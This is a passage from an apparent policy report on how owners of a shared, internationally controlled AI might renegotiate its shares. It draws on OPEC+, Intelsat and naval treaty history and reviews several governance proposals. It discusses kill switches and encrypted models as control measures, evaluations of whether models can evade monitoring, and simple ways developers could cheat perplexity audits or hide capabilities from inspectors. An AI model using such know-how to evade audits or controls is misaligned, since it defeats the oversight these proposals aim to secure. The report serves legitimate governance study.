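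On November 30, Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026) carried a report that Iraqi officials had discussed suspending their country's membership if the group kept refusing a higher ceiling. They had then called Saudi officials, who rejected the request. The report also said that over the summer the United States had encouraged Iraq to leave, while American oil companies were planning investments there. Iraq's oil ministry denied any plan to suspend membership or leave. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reported on December 2 that the ministry had issued a statement calling the disagreement purely technical and reaffirming its commitment to OPEC+. Iraq remains a member, but its capacity has not been settled.

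A low power weight works only if the new shares take effect without anyone's consent. OPEC+ had a formula and a measurement but still needed agreement on the result, so Iraq could bargain over the measurement and hint at leaving. The two-party models also leave out the American role, in which an outsider may improve one party's outside option for its own reasons. For a shared AI, the outsider could be a chip-making country outside the treaty that offers to supply one of the owners.

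### Honest measurement can cost more than lying

An audit makes it harder for members to claim wells that don't exist, but it doesn't stop them from drilling real ones, which cost far more than a false claim. In the earlier example, three members can each produce 10. If nobody checks and all three claim 12, each still gets a quota of 8 and nobody has spent anything. With auditors, all three have to build the extra capacity to claim 12, and each still gets 8.

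Audits of a shared AI's owners could likewise increase spending on threats if the division rule still rewards strength. A government that might have bluffed about a secret AI program would have to build one. To reduce this spending, the parties would have to combine the audit with a lower power weight or with limits on what they may build.

If no one checks the parties' claims, the party that exaggerates most gets the largest share, whatever its real strength, and a stronger but more honest party may then leave. An audit is therefore more useful for keeping an agreement together than for saving money, though in OPEC+ it has not yet done either. A treaty for a shared AI would need to settle in advance who does the measuring, how a party can appeal, and which shares apply during an appeal. Choosing an auditor would be at least as delicate as it was in OPEC+, since neither the United States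 nor China is likely to open its data centers to a firm from the other.

### Where oil differs from AI

A government that opens an oil field to get a larger quota can still sell the oil for decades, inside or outside the alliance, so the only waste is the cost of building too early or leaving wells idle. Spare capacity even benefits importers, because it can replace oil lost in a crisis. Missiles aimed at a data center have no such benefits. A separate AI program is more like an oil field, but in the simplest contest model, useful by-products lead the parties to build more and leave the total waste unchanged.

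New wells also do no direct harm to other members. When Saudi Arabia opens a field, Iraq's wells work as well as before, and Iraq loses only through a smaller quota or a lower price. Cutting off a rival's chips harms it directly, and the capacity rule rewards nothing comparable. OPEC+ therefore provides evidence about parties that improve their own fallback, but little about how far states would go to damage each other's.

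Oil quotas are easier to exceed than shares in a jointly controlled AI's goals would be. Kazakhstan and the UAE both appear to have exceeded their quotas, and being able to do this makes winning a larger quota less valuable. If the AI reliably followed its agreed goals, a party couldn't quietly take more than its share, so each renegotiation would matter more.

Countries can also leave OPEC and return, as Ecuador and Gabon did, and the oil market kept working while they were out. The loser of a struggle over a powerful AI might have nothing to return to, so an owner with a disputed audit would have more reason than an OPEC member to arm while the talks dragged on.

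## Treaties with scheduled renegotiation: Intelsat and the naval treaties

OPEC+ has not yet completed a reset under its capacity rule, but two older agreements reached renegotiations that their founders had planned, and one of them survived. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), founded in 1964, owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. The members of both agreements knew years ahead roughly when they would bargain again.

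### Intelsat's temporary terms

In 1964, the United States was far ahead of its allies in satellites and rockets. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. They had almost no alternative to an agreement with the United States, and Intelsat's first terms reflected this.

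Votes followed each country's expected use of the satellites, estimated from its international telephone traffic. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers, which helped a country that included Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, according to Forethought. Müller (1987), in *International Collaboration in Advanced Technology*, gives 61 percent, with 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. New members could receive at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' votes shrank in proportion, but the American vote could never fall below 50.5 percent. (Müller's figure fits this floor better, since 83 percent of 61 is 50.6.)

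Important decisions required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. If a dispute over budgets, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5 percent, which was exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it. Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorized, cast the American votes and managed the system.

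The allies accepted these terms only because they were temporary. The interim agreement obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, which it did in 1969. American officials expected the new terms to be less favorable to their country. The reset interval, T, was thus about five years.

By then the Europeans had several complaints. Intelsat couldn't sign the contracts for its third generation of satellites until an American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, approved them. European countries paid 28 percent of the costs, but their companies received 4.5 percent of the work. At the conference, the Europeans demanded an end to the American majority, an international manager in place of Comsat, and more freedom for members to run other satellite systems.

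### Did France and West Germany build Symphonie for the talks?

In June 1967, less than two years before the conference, France and West Germany merged their national satellite projects into one called Symphonie. It had two satellites over the Atlantic, each able to relay two television channels or several hundred telephone calls. Both countries were founding members of Intelsat, which was meant to be the world's only satellite communications system, so Symphonie was much like a separate AI program run by two of the owners of a shared one.

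The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), a confidential memorandum from the middle of the talks, lists catching up with the United States in aerospace technology as a primary motive for the project. The two governments also hoped that the experience would help their companies win more Intelsat contracts. The CIA thought that France in particular "almost certainly" saw the project as a source of political leverage over international space communications. This was a guess by analysts working for the other side in the talks, and the memorandum cites no French or German document to support it.

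French behavior gives the guess some support. The two governments first called Symphonie purely experimental, which would have made it eligible for American technical help. Within a few months, they said unofficially that it was the first stage of a working system and that they would press for regional systems in the permanent treaty. But late in 1968 a French official said that they had dropped the idea of using Symphonie itself commercially. That November, the American embassy in Paris reported that France had mentioned so many possible uses for the satellite that it had probably not chosen one. The lack of a clear use is consistent with a bargaining chip, but also with an industrial project still looking for customers.

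Historians of the European space program put more weight on impatience. Russo (1993), in *The Early Development of the Telecommunications Satellite Programme*, writes that slow progress on projects involving all of Western Europe had annoyed France and Germany. Müller agrees, and adds that West Germany was eager to develop its small space industry. A French account by AAAR (2014) is closer to the CIA's view, because it presents Symphonie as an example of the regional networks France tried to use to counter American dominance in Intelsat.

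The costs also make it unlikely that votes were the main aim. Symphonie's budget rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970. By Müller's figures, Intelsat's members contributed $128 million in total from 1964 to 1968, including $35 million from Europe. France and West Germany each had about 6 percent of the votes, and any reduction in the American vote would benefit dozens of other countries that had paid nothing for Symphonie. The British Post Office preferred to let others build, and argued that Europe should focus on getting better terms for its industry inside Intelsat.

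Leverage was probably a secondary motive, stronger for France than for West Germany. But if only a quarter of the budget was for leverage, the two countries still spent nearly as much on it as all of Europe had put into the shared system in its first years.

### Who would launch it?

France and West Germany could build their satellite, Symphonie, but had no reliable way to get it into orbit. Europe's own rocket, Europa II, had not yet flown. In 1968 a European mission went to Washington to ask about American rockets. Müller reports that the answer was ambiguous. The United States would launch experimental satellites, but working ones only if they were compatible with Intelsat, and nobody could yet say what compatibility meant. In October, NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee, provided that both sides could agree that it was experimental.

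In two memorandums from the following month, officials connected launches with the coming conference. In *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, O'Malley (1968) briefed J. D. O'Connell, the White House's director of telecommunications management. The Europeans had proposed letting a group of countries with close economic or cultural ties set up their own system after consulting Intelsat, without needing its approval. John Johnson of Comsat wanted to accept the proposal, but O'Malley advised voting against it and leaving the question to the conference in February.

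O'Connell went further the next day in the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), writing that launch services were the one area in which the United States could protect Intelsat. He argued that before the conference "no launch commitment ought to be made, even to the Canadians", unless it adequately protected American interests in Intelsat. If the United States launched an independent satellite for Canada, he reasoned, France would immediately ask for the same help with Symphonie, and refusing would make the United States look as if it were rigging the rules.

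This is the clearest written evidence in either case that an official wanted to limit a partner's outside option because a renegotiation was approaching. But O'Connell was giving advice, and NASA had already made its conditional offer to launch Symphonie. The United States had restricted help with foreign communications satellites since 1965. O'Connell also had reasons unrelated to votes. He feared that large countries would design regional systems for themselves and neglect small countries, and that a looser policy would help the Soviet Union build a competing network, Intersputnik.

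Withholding a promise of launches did the United States almost no harm at first, but considerable harm later, because doubts about American launches strengthened the French argument that Europe needed its own rocket. Europa II failed on its only flight, in November 1971, and in July 1973 European ministers approved a new rocket, Ariane, which went on to win most of the world's commercial launches. American policy was supposed to prevent Europe from gaining this capacity. The ministers had other reasons for approving Ariane, but historians generally agree that the policy influenced their decision.

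American rockets launched the Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Badenoch notes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the contract with NASA ruled out commercial use. Intelsat's new treaty had been in force for nearly two years by the first launch, so Symphonie could have influenced the talks only as a planned alternative.

### How the American vote fell to 40 percent

The conference opened on February 24, 1969, and ended after four weeks without a decision. The members met again in 1970 and 1971 and agreed on a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The interim terms continued until then, so the United States kept its majority for four more years. As with Iraq's disputed oil capacity, delay helped the members that the old terms favored.

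The Europeans eventually got most of what they had asked for. The new treaty capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the satellites. Comsat had to hand over the management by 1979. The treaty also allowed regional systems if they were technically compatible with Intelsat and did not do it "significant economic harm".

The CIA attributed the concession on regional systems to pressure from Symphonie's backers, other West European countries and Japan. None of these sources credits Symphonie with the cap on votes, and other explanations fit better. American officials had expected since 1964, three years before Symphonie began, that they would lose influence. By Müller's count, Intelsat had grown from 12 members to 86 by 1969, and settling disputed points at the final conference required a two-thirds majority. Japan and Australia, which had no rival system to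 use as a threat, wrote the proposal that broke the deadlock. The United States also wanted the system to win friends in the Cold War, which was unlikely while it outvoted everyone else.

The members' alternatives to Intelsat could still have influenced the talks indirectly. In July 1970, between two rounds of talks, European ministers endorsed a regional satellite system that would cost about $450 million. But Russo (1994), in *ESRO's Telecommunications Programme and the OTS Project (1970-1974)*, reports that they released only about $5 million for the first year. One aim was to prepare European companies to compete for Intelsat's later satellites, so the system was partly a way to do better within Intelsat. Müller thinks the frustrating talks strengthened Europe's will to build a competitive industry. If he is right, Europe did some of this building because of the renegotiation, not to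 prepare for it.

Building skill may have had a more direct effect on contracts. According to the CIA, companies outside the United States received none of the spending on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third and at least 28 percent on the fourth. By 1972, however, 92 percent of Intelsat's total spending had gone to the United States.

The treaty limited American votes but left the United States in control of its rockets, and it then recovered some of its influence through its launch policy. In October 1970, the State Department told the Europeans that it would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it. The Europeans took this to mean they needed the support of just over a third of the members. Four months later, the department changed its position and required two thirds to vote in favor.

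### Battleships by ratio, cruisers by choice

The Washington Naval Treaty left a much larger gap of the same kind. When the conference opened in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval power. The 15 still under construction would have totaled 618,000 tons. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

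Hughes had proposed limits on smaller ships as well. France refused to limit submarines at the proposed level, and Britain would not limit the ships it needed to fight submarines. So the treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but let each country build as many as it liked. It also provided for a conference in 1931, eight years after it took effect, and allowed any member to end it after 1936 with two years' notice.

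All three leading navies then built cruisers close to the permitted maximum. President Coolidge called an extra conference at Geneva in 1927, and the powers held the next one in London in 1930, a year early. The table counts cruisers with 8-inch guns from the day work on the hull began, in the tons that the governments declared:

| | Begun by the Geneva conference, June 1927 | Begun by the London conference, January 1930 | London limit for 8-inch cruisers | London limit for cruisers with smaller guns |
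|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 12 ships, 118,400 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 10 ships, 88,400 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |
| United States | 2 ships, 20,000 tons | 8 ships, 80,000 tons | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |

The Geneva conference failed after six weeks. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted large ships with a long range. It proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each country, which was far too little for 70 cruisers. It also wanted equality with Britain, whose navy had started six times as many of the new ships.

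The London treaty finally limited every important type of warship for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Britain accepted 50 cruisers instead of 70, and each of the three countries could have 52,700 tons of submarines. Britain and Japan were allowed exactly as many 8-inch cruisers as they had already finished or begun.

### For the conference table or for war?

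There is little sign that any of the three governments started building a cruiser mainly to influence the talks, although that match looks like a strong reason to build before a conference.

Congress authorized the eight American ships in December 1924, more than two years before Coolidge called the Geneva conference. After the conference failed, his administration asked Congress for 71 new warships. In February 1929, Congress approved 15 cruisers and an aircraft carrier, and let the president suspend the work if the powers agreed on new limits. The suspension clause is the best evidence that the buildup was meant for bargaining. But the United States had not begun any of the 15 cruisers when the London conference opened. It entered the talks with 23 cruisers built, begun or authorized, and settled for 18. The five it gave up had cost almost nothing, like the extra oil reserves that OPEC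 members reported in the 1980s.

Britain had ordinary reasons to build cruisers. Many of its existing ones dated from the First World War and were wearing out, and a Labour government ordered five new ones in 1924 partly to relieve unemployment in the shipyards. In July 1929, before the London conference, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald suspended two planned cruisers, and President Hoover delayed three American ones in return. A simple arming model predicts the opposite. Both leaders were new and wanted a deal, which may explain the conference's success just as well as the ships on order do.

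Japan was building for war with the United States. Its navy planned to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific, using heavy cruisers designed for that purpose, and then defeat it in one great battle. Japanese planners calculated that they needed 70 percent of American naval strength to do this.

Between the two conferences, the three powers began 11 of these cruisers, totaling 108,400 tons. Probably almost none were meant purely for bargaining, though bargaining had a larger effect on orders and timing. Ships built for war still count in a negotiation, and Britain and Japan benefited from theirs because the London treaty let them keep every one.

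In the same 1930 talks, the parties were already bargaining over how strong they would be at the next renegotiation. The treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in 8-inch cruisers, but the United States agreed not to complete the last three of its 18 ships until 1936, 1937 and 1938. When the powers met again in 1935, as the treaty required, Japan would therefore have 108,400 tons to at most 150,000 for the United States, or 72 percent of the American tonnage. The treaty also provided that nothing in it would prejudice any party's position at that conference.

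### Japan leaves

Japan's naval command opposed the London terms, and the government had to promise it a new building program. In November 1930, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through, and he died the following year. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of the treaties forced pro-treaty officers out of the navy's leadership. In December 1934, the government gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain, and when both refused, its delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936.

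The schedule gave Japan a legal date for leaving, but its reasons lay mostly in domestic politics. Before Japan gave notice, its navy had started designing the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the permitted size. A treaty without an end date might have lasted a little longer, but it's hard to see how it could have held a government that was preparing to break out of it.

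Japan also overestimated what it could do on its own. The treaty ratio that its navy resented had protected it from an arms race against a much larger economy. In July 1940, the US Congress authorized about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single law, compared with the roughly 760,000 tons that the treaties had allowed Japan in all the main categories.

### What a limit leaves open

The limits did restrain the ships they covered. The United States began no battleships between the Washington conference and 1937, although capital ships faced the same schedule of conferences as cruisers. Some of the building effort moved to cruisers, but far from all of it. The cruisers with 8-inch guns that all three powers together had begun by January 1930 totaled 335,200 tons, a little over half the tonnage of the unfinished capital ships that the United States alone had offered to scrap.

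The London limits again shifted the competition to other types of ship. Japan had used up its allowance of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so it built four large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. It designed them to take 8-inch guns later, and fitted those guns in 1939 and 1940. The United States and Britain responded by building large cruisers with 6-inch guns. The London treaty also exempted most ships of up to 600 tons. Japan put so many weapons on its small torpedo boats that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934, killing about 100 men.

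For a shared AI, a limit on the chips in each party's separate program would likewise leave algorithms, trained staff and control over other countries' supplies open to competition. Limits may still be worth having, since the naval ones probably saved a good deal of money. But the naval experience suggests that a treaty should cover the closest substitutes for whatever it limits from the start, because by 1930 Britain and Japan could insist on keeping the ones they had already built.

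The naval powers also limited each other's alternatives to an agreement. In 1921, American codebreakers read the instructions from Tokyo that allowed Japan's delegates to accept 60 percent instead of 70, and Hughes held out until they did. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan accepted similar restrictions on some of its islands. Neither side had to build anything to make the other less able to attack. These agreed limits lasted until the treaty expired. The American restrictions on launches, which Europe had never accepted, instead helped to produce a rival rocket.

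Neither history can establish that a scheduled renegotiation raises spending on threats. This report includes them because their renegotiations were important and contested, and a treaty that its members renewed without trouble would have left fewer secret memorandums to find. There is also no Intelsat without a 1969 conference, or Washington treaty with permanent ratios, to compare them with. The three navies might have built just as many cruisers with no conference in view, since no treaty limited the number of cruisers throughout the 1920s. France and West Germany might have built Symphonie anyway to support their industries. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between battleships and cruisers, but it tests the effect of a limit rather than the effect of a scheduled renegotiation.

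## Proposals for internationally controlled AI

In January 2026, the research group Forethought drafted a treaty to set up an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on Intelsat's temporary founding terms. The draft is an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can, more cheaply. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished research that the group doesn't plan to continue, and the draft's author expects many of the details to be wrong. But the draft specifies percentages, voting rules and a deadline for new terms, which is enough detail to work out what incentives it would create.

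### Votes under the draft treaty

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four that are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would own equity, which earns a part of the profits, and countries' votes would follow their equity:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
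| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, half of it by population | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23% | Countries only |

The proposal gives the United States a majority because, without the project, it would probably dominate AI anyway. The founding terms would thus already reflect what each country could get without an agreement, as Intelsat's did.

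With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could decide most matters alone, but not changes to the AI's alignment targets, the basic goals and principles that its developers train it to follow. Those changes would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a change it wanted.

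Members would use these votes to decide on constraints, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country. A country with 2 percent of the equity would get 2 percent of the profits, but its interests would have no fixed weight in what the AI tries to achieve. A later renegotiation would therefore cover profits, votes and alignment targets, and a country could concede on one to gain on another.

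The treaty text in the appendix leaves out the condition about founding members, probably by oversight, and requires only two thirds of the votes. The last 23 percent of the equity goes on sale in stages, and companies that buy it get no votes. If only equity held by countries counts, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It could then set the alignment targets and amend the treaty on its own, and so write the terms that are supposed to replace the treaty.

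### One renegotiation with a movable date

The proposed treaty would be only an interim arrangement, to avoid locking in major decisions. Its members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

The draft has no procedure for these talks and no rule for what happens if they fail. If the interim terms continued, the United States would gain from delay, as it did in the Intelsat talks, and from a committee that was slow to recognize AGI. If the treaty lapsed, whoever could do best alone would have the advantage.

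A single renegotiation can cause as much arming as a series of them. If the final terms last forever, everything the AI produces afterward is at stake at once. In the earlier illustration of resets every ten years, arming used up 18 of the AI's total value of 100. Arming for one final reset in year 10 would use up the same amount. This assumes that strength fully determines the new terms. A rule that kept the old terms in force until two thirds of the members agreed on new ones would reduce the reward for strength, but it would also preserve any unfairness in the original bargain.

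### Leverage before and after the founding

Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to bring the United States into the project, but doesn't discuss building up threats before the project's goals are renegotiated. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold chips and the machines that make them, or supply China instead. Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or threaten cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. They could also start an "Airbus for AGI", a rival program like the European aircraft maker, or buy as many chips as possible and announce that they would use them only in an international project.

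Many of these threats seem unlikely today, as the author acknowledges, but would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close. They might not need to be very credible, because the project would require little of the United States. Stockpiling chips would waste less than the other threats if the deal went through, since the joint data centers could use the chips. But if the talks took five years, many of the chips would be out of date.

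Most of these threats would still be available before the definitive talks. The draft limits outside training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Its effect on each kind of threat capacity would be roughly this:

| Threat capacity | What the draft restricts | What it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AI program | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP needs the project's approval and oversight | Smaller training runs, skilled staff and unused research |
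| Denial of inputs | Members gain the ability to buy advanced chips | Each country still controls its own chip industry |
| Military force | Decrypting the model takes six of the nine founders | Each host country could seize the data centers on its territory |
| Economic leverage | Declaring a non-member not in good standing takes two thirds of the votes | Such a country loses all AI-related trade, which is a new threat |

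The United States would host half of the data centers. To guard against an American takeover after AGI, every data center would have a kill switch that the leaders of all nine founding countries could access. The draft leaves open whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, New Zealand, with perhaps 2 percent of the equity, could stop the whole project. Under division rules that reward the power to harm, such as the CoCo value, that ability would be worth far more than 2 percent in a negotiation.

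The switches could also reduce arming. They cost the founders almost nothing, and everyone gets one, so they might replace threats that countries would otherwise have to pay for. But a country could prepare for the talks by finding a way around the switches on its own territory, and the United States would have the most to gain from this.

Kill switches and an encrypted model divided among the founders would also make a collapse destroy more of the AI's value. If 52 percent of the equity is worth 52 percent of that value, the formula for when fixed shares survive implies that the United States would stay in the project even if it were certain to win a fight, as long as a collapse destroyed at least 48 percent of the value. In the contest models, a large loss from breakdown also lowers arming, so these safeguards against an American takeover might also reduce arming before the definitive talks,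 but only if no member could easily build a similar model on its own.

That condition may already fail. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A treaty member could therefore use more than ten times as much computing power as those models needed without permission.

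*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) described the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. The project could lower its limit, since the draft allows changes as algorithms improve. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. But a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would require inspectors to watch many more computers, and each improvement in algorithms would make it outdated again.

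### A company open to foreign investors

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes using a company instead of a treaty organization. In the fullest version, one American corporation develops AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide can buy its stock, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. Different classes of stock could carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI, and that rivals who own part of the company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

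In this model, stakes change hands whenever owners trade, so there is no scheduled renegotiation. This reduces waste, because a country that wants a larger stake pays the previous owner, who can spend the money on something else, whereas money spent on missiles is gone. Building a rival AI program doesn't earn a country more stock either.

As the host government, the United States could still regulate the company, restrict what it sells abroad or halt its work. It would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The value of the owners' stakes would depend on that promise, which a government might reconsider after any election.

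Bostrom therefore wants foreign governments to be able to retaliate. The company could put data centers abroad, where the host countries could seize them as a last resort. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys for sending regular messages to the American data centers, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries could shut down the data centers by withholding their messages, but five could not. This kill switch is safer than one that any single government can use, because one small country can't threaten to stop the whole project unless it gets a better deal.

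Other threats would remain. The United States would keep its export controls on chips, and Bostrom suggests it could offer stock with extra votes to countries that help enforce them. Those countries would then gain votes for weakening a rival's outside option. Bostrom also thinks China might continue its own AI program even if it owned a large stake and trusted American promises, because it would fear depending on a foreign supplier. Foreign ownership might reduce the urgency or scale of such programs, but currently not enough to end them.

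Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, after which governance may need to change fundamentally. The owners would then have to renegotiate too, but with no set date or agreed starting point. Governments that expected this would have reasons to arm that the stock market couldn't remove.

### One laboratory, two versions

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The joint laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would split roughly equally the computing power for running the models.

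This proposal avoids the hardest part of sharing an AI, which is having a single system weigh American goals against Chinese ones. Each country has its own version and is allotted computing power instead of a share in a joint system. The proposal includes no voting rules or date for revising the division.

Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI has too many civilian uses for either country to give it up. A model is also easy to copy, so both countries can have the best one at the same time. But one country might secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. To address this, they propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, with both governments directing their AI investments into it.

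If the partnership ended, each country would have a copy of the model, about half the computing power, and researchers who knew most of what the other side's researchers knew, so the breakdown loss could be small. At a loss of 10 percent, an equal split would fail once one side was more than 1.25 times as strong as the other. The laboratory would make the two countries' threats equal but wouldn't remove them. Goldstein and Salib want the threats to be equal because that would preserve the existing balance of power. But in models of repeated renegotiation, equal rivals arm the most, so regularly reopening the division of computing power would be risky.

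Equal computing power would also require the United States to give up its chip controls against China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how much the two governments disagreed in September. China objected that the controls were an attempt to hold back its development, the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying China would not join one.

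### Measuring a separate AI program

Any limit on separate AI programs, or division rule that rewards AI strength, needs a measure of what a program can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested comparing AI developers by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower figure, or "loss", means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

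The reply came from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure therefore misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

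| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. It could also push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. No one can directly compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels, because each company measures loss on its own data.

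Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily provide common test data, but they show that cheating would be simple. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

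Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on perplexity, as a standard that developers could improve later. They worry more about progress that a developer makes but doesn't use. While a limit holds, researchers can keep finding better algorithms, and a company that later breaks the limit can catch up very quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a similar concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the wait to improve their training methods.

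Unused algorithms would be an almost ideal threat for countries that share an AI. A member could improve its outside option while obeying every limit on training, then reveal its results just before the AI's goals are renegotiated. Its ideas and small experiments would be harder to find than a data center. Larsen and colleagues also want to limit algorithmic progress, but a treaty restricting research would be harder to enforce than one restricting training runs.

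Capability can also change faster than auditors can measure it. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. OPEC+ allowed nine months for its first audit. At the new rate, an audit of that length would span more than five years of progress at the old rate, so members would spend the talks arguing about outdated figures.

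Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how a company divides its computing power between uses. That measure might be the most useful for detecting a build-up before the AI's goals are renegotiated, since a country that suddenly moved its chips from selling services to training would stand out.

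Inspection has worked only partly even with a willing company. The evaluation organization METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers. This fear would be much stronger with inspectors from a rival state, because the rival could use what they learned to build its own threats.

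Another obstacle is the order of inspections. Before the September talks, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV argued that the United States should first submit its own companies to outside audits, according to the Center for American Progress. An inspection treaty would therefore probably have to start on both sides at once. There would also be conflicting incentives if inspectors used the same measure to enforce limits and to determine shares, because a country would want to look weak for the first purpose and strong for the second.

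### Caps and population formulas

A cap on shares does not require measuring capability, and the contest model suggests that it can reduce arming, but only if the cap falls within a narrow range. In the example with a prize of 100 and a breakdown loss of 0.4, two equal parties each spend 15 and keep 35. If the treaty caps each party's share at 70, nothing changes, because a party that disarmed would get only 30. If the cap is 60, each party can secure 40 without spending anything, so together they spend at most 20 on average instead of 30.

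A cap of 60 is also the lowest safe cap in this example, because a party certain to win a fight expects 60 from fighting and would leave the agreement if it got less. If a collapse would destroy less than a third of the value, no cap can both keep such a party in the agreement and reduce arming between equals.

Forethought's draft fixes American equity at 52 percent, but only for the interim period. To discourage a build-up, the members would have to agree at the founding on a cap for the definitive terms, and the United States has little reason to accept one lower than what it already has. The cap would also need to cover votes. In Bostrom's example, one class of stock has one vote per share and another has 1,000, but shares of both classes have the same right to profits. A country with 1,000 shares of the second class would have as many votes as the owners of a million ordinary shares,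 while staying far below a 20 percent limit on stock.

Population formulas are even harder to influence by arming, because a military buildup can't raise a country's population within a few years. Forethought's draft allocates 5 percent of the equity by population and divides another 5 percent equally among countries. If the final terms kept both allocations and left the other 90 percent to bargaining, the power weight w would be 0.9, and arming would fall by only 10 percent.

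Applying the formula to everything would change much more. The United States has about 45 percent of the nine founding countries' combined population, but the draft gives it 78 percent of their equity. If China joined on the same basis, the American share would drop to about 16 percent. The United States would then have less reason to arm and a strong reason to keep China out. It might also leave. If it were certain to win a fight, it would accept a 45 percent share only when a collapse would destroy at least 55 percent of the AI's value, and a 16 percent share only when a collapse would destroy at least 84 percent.
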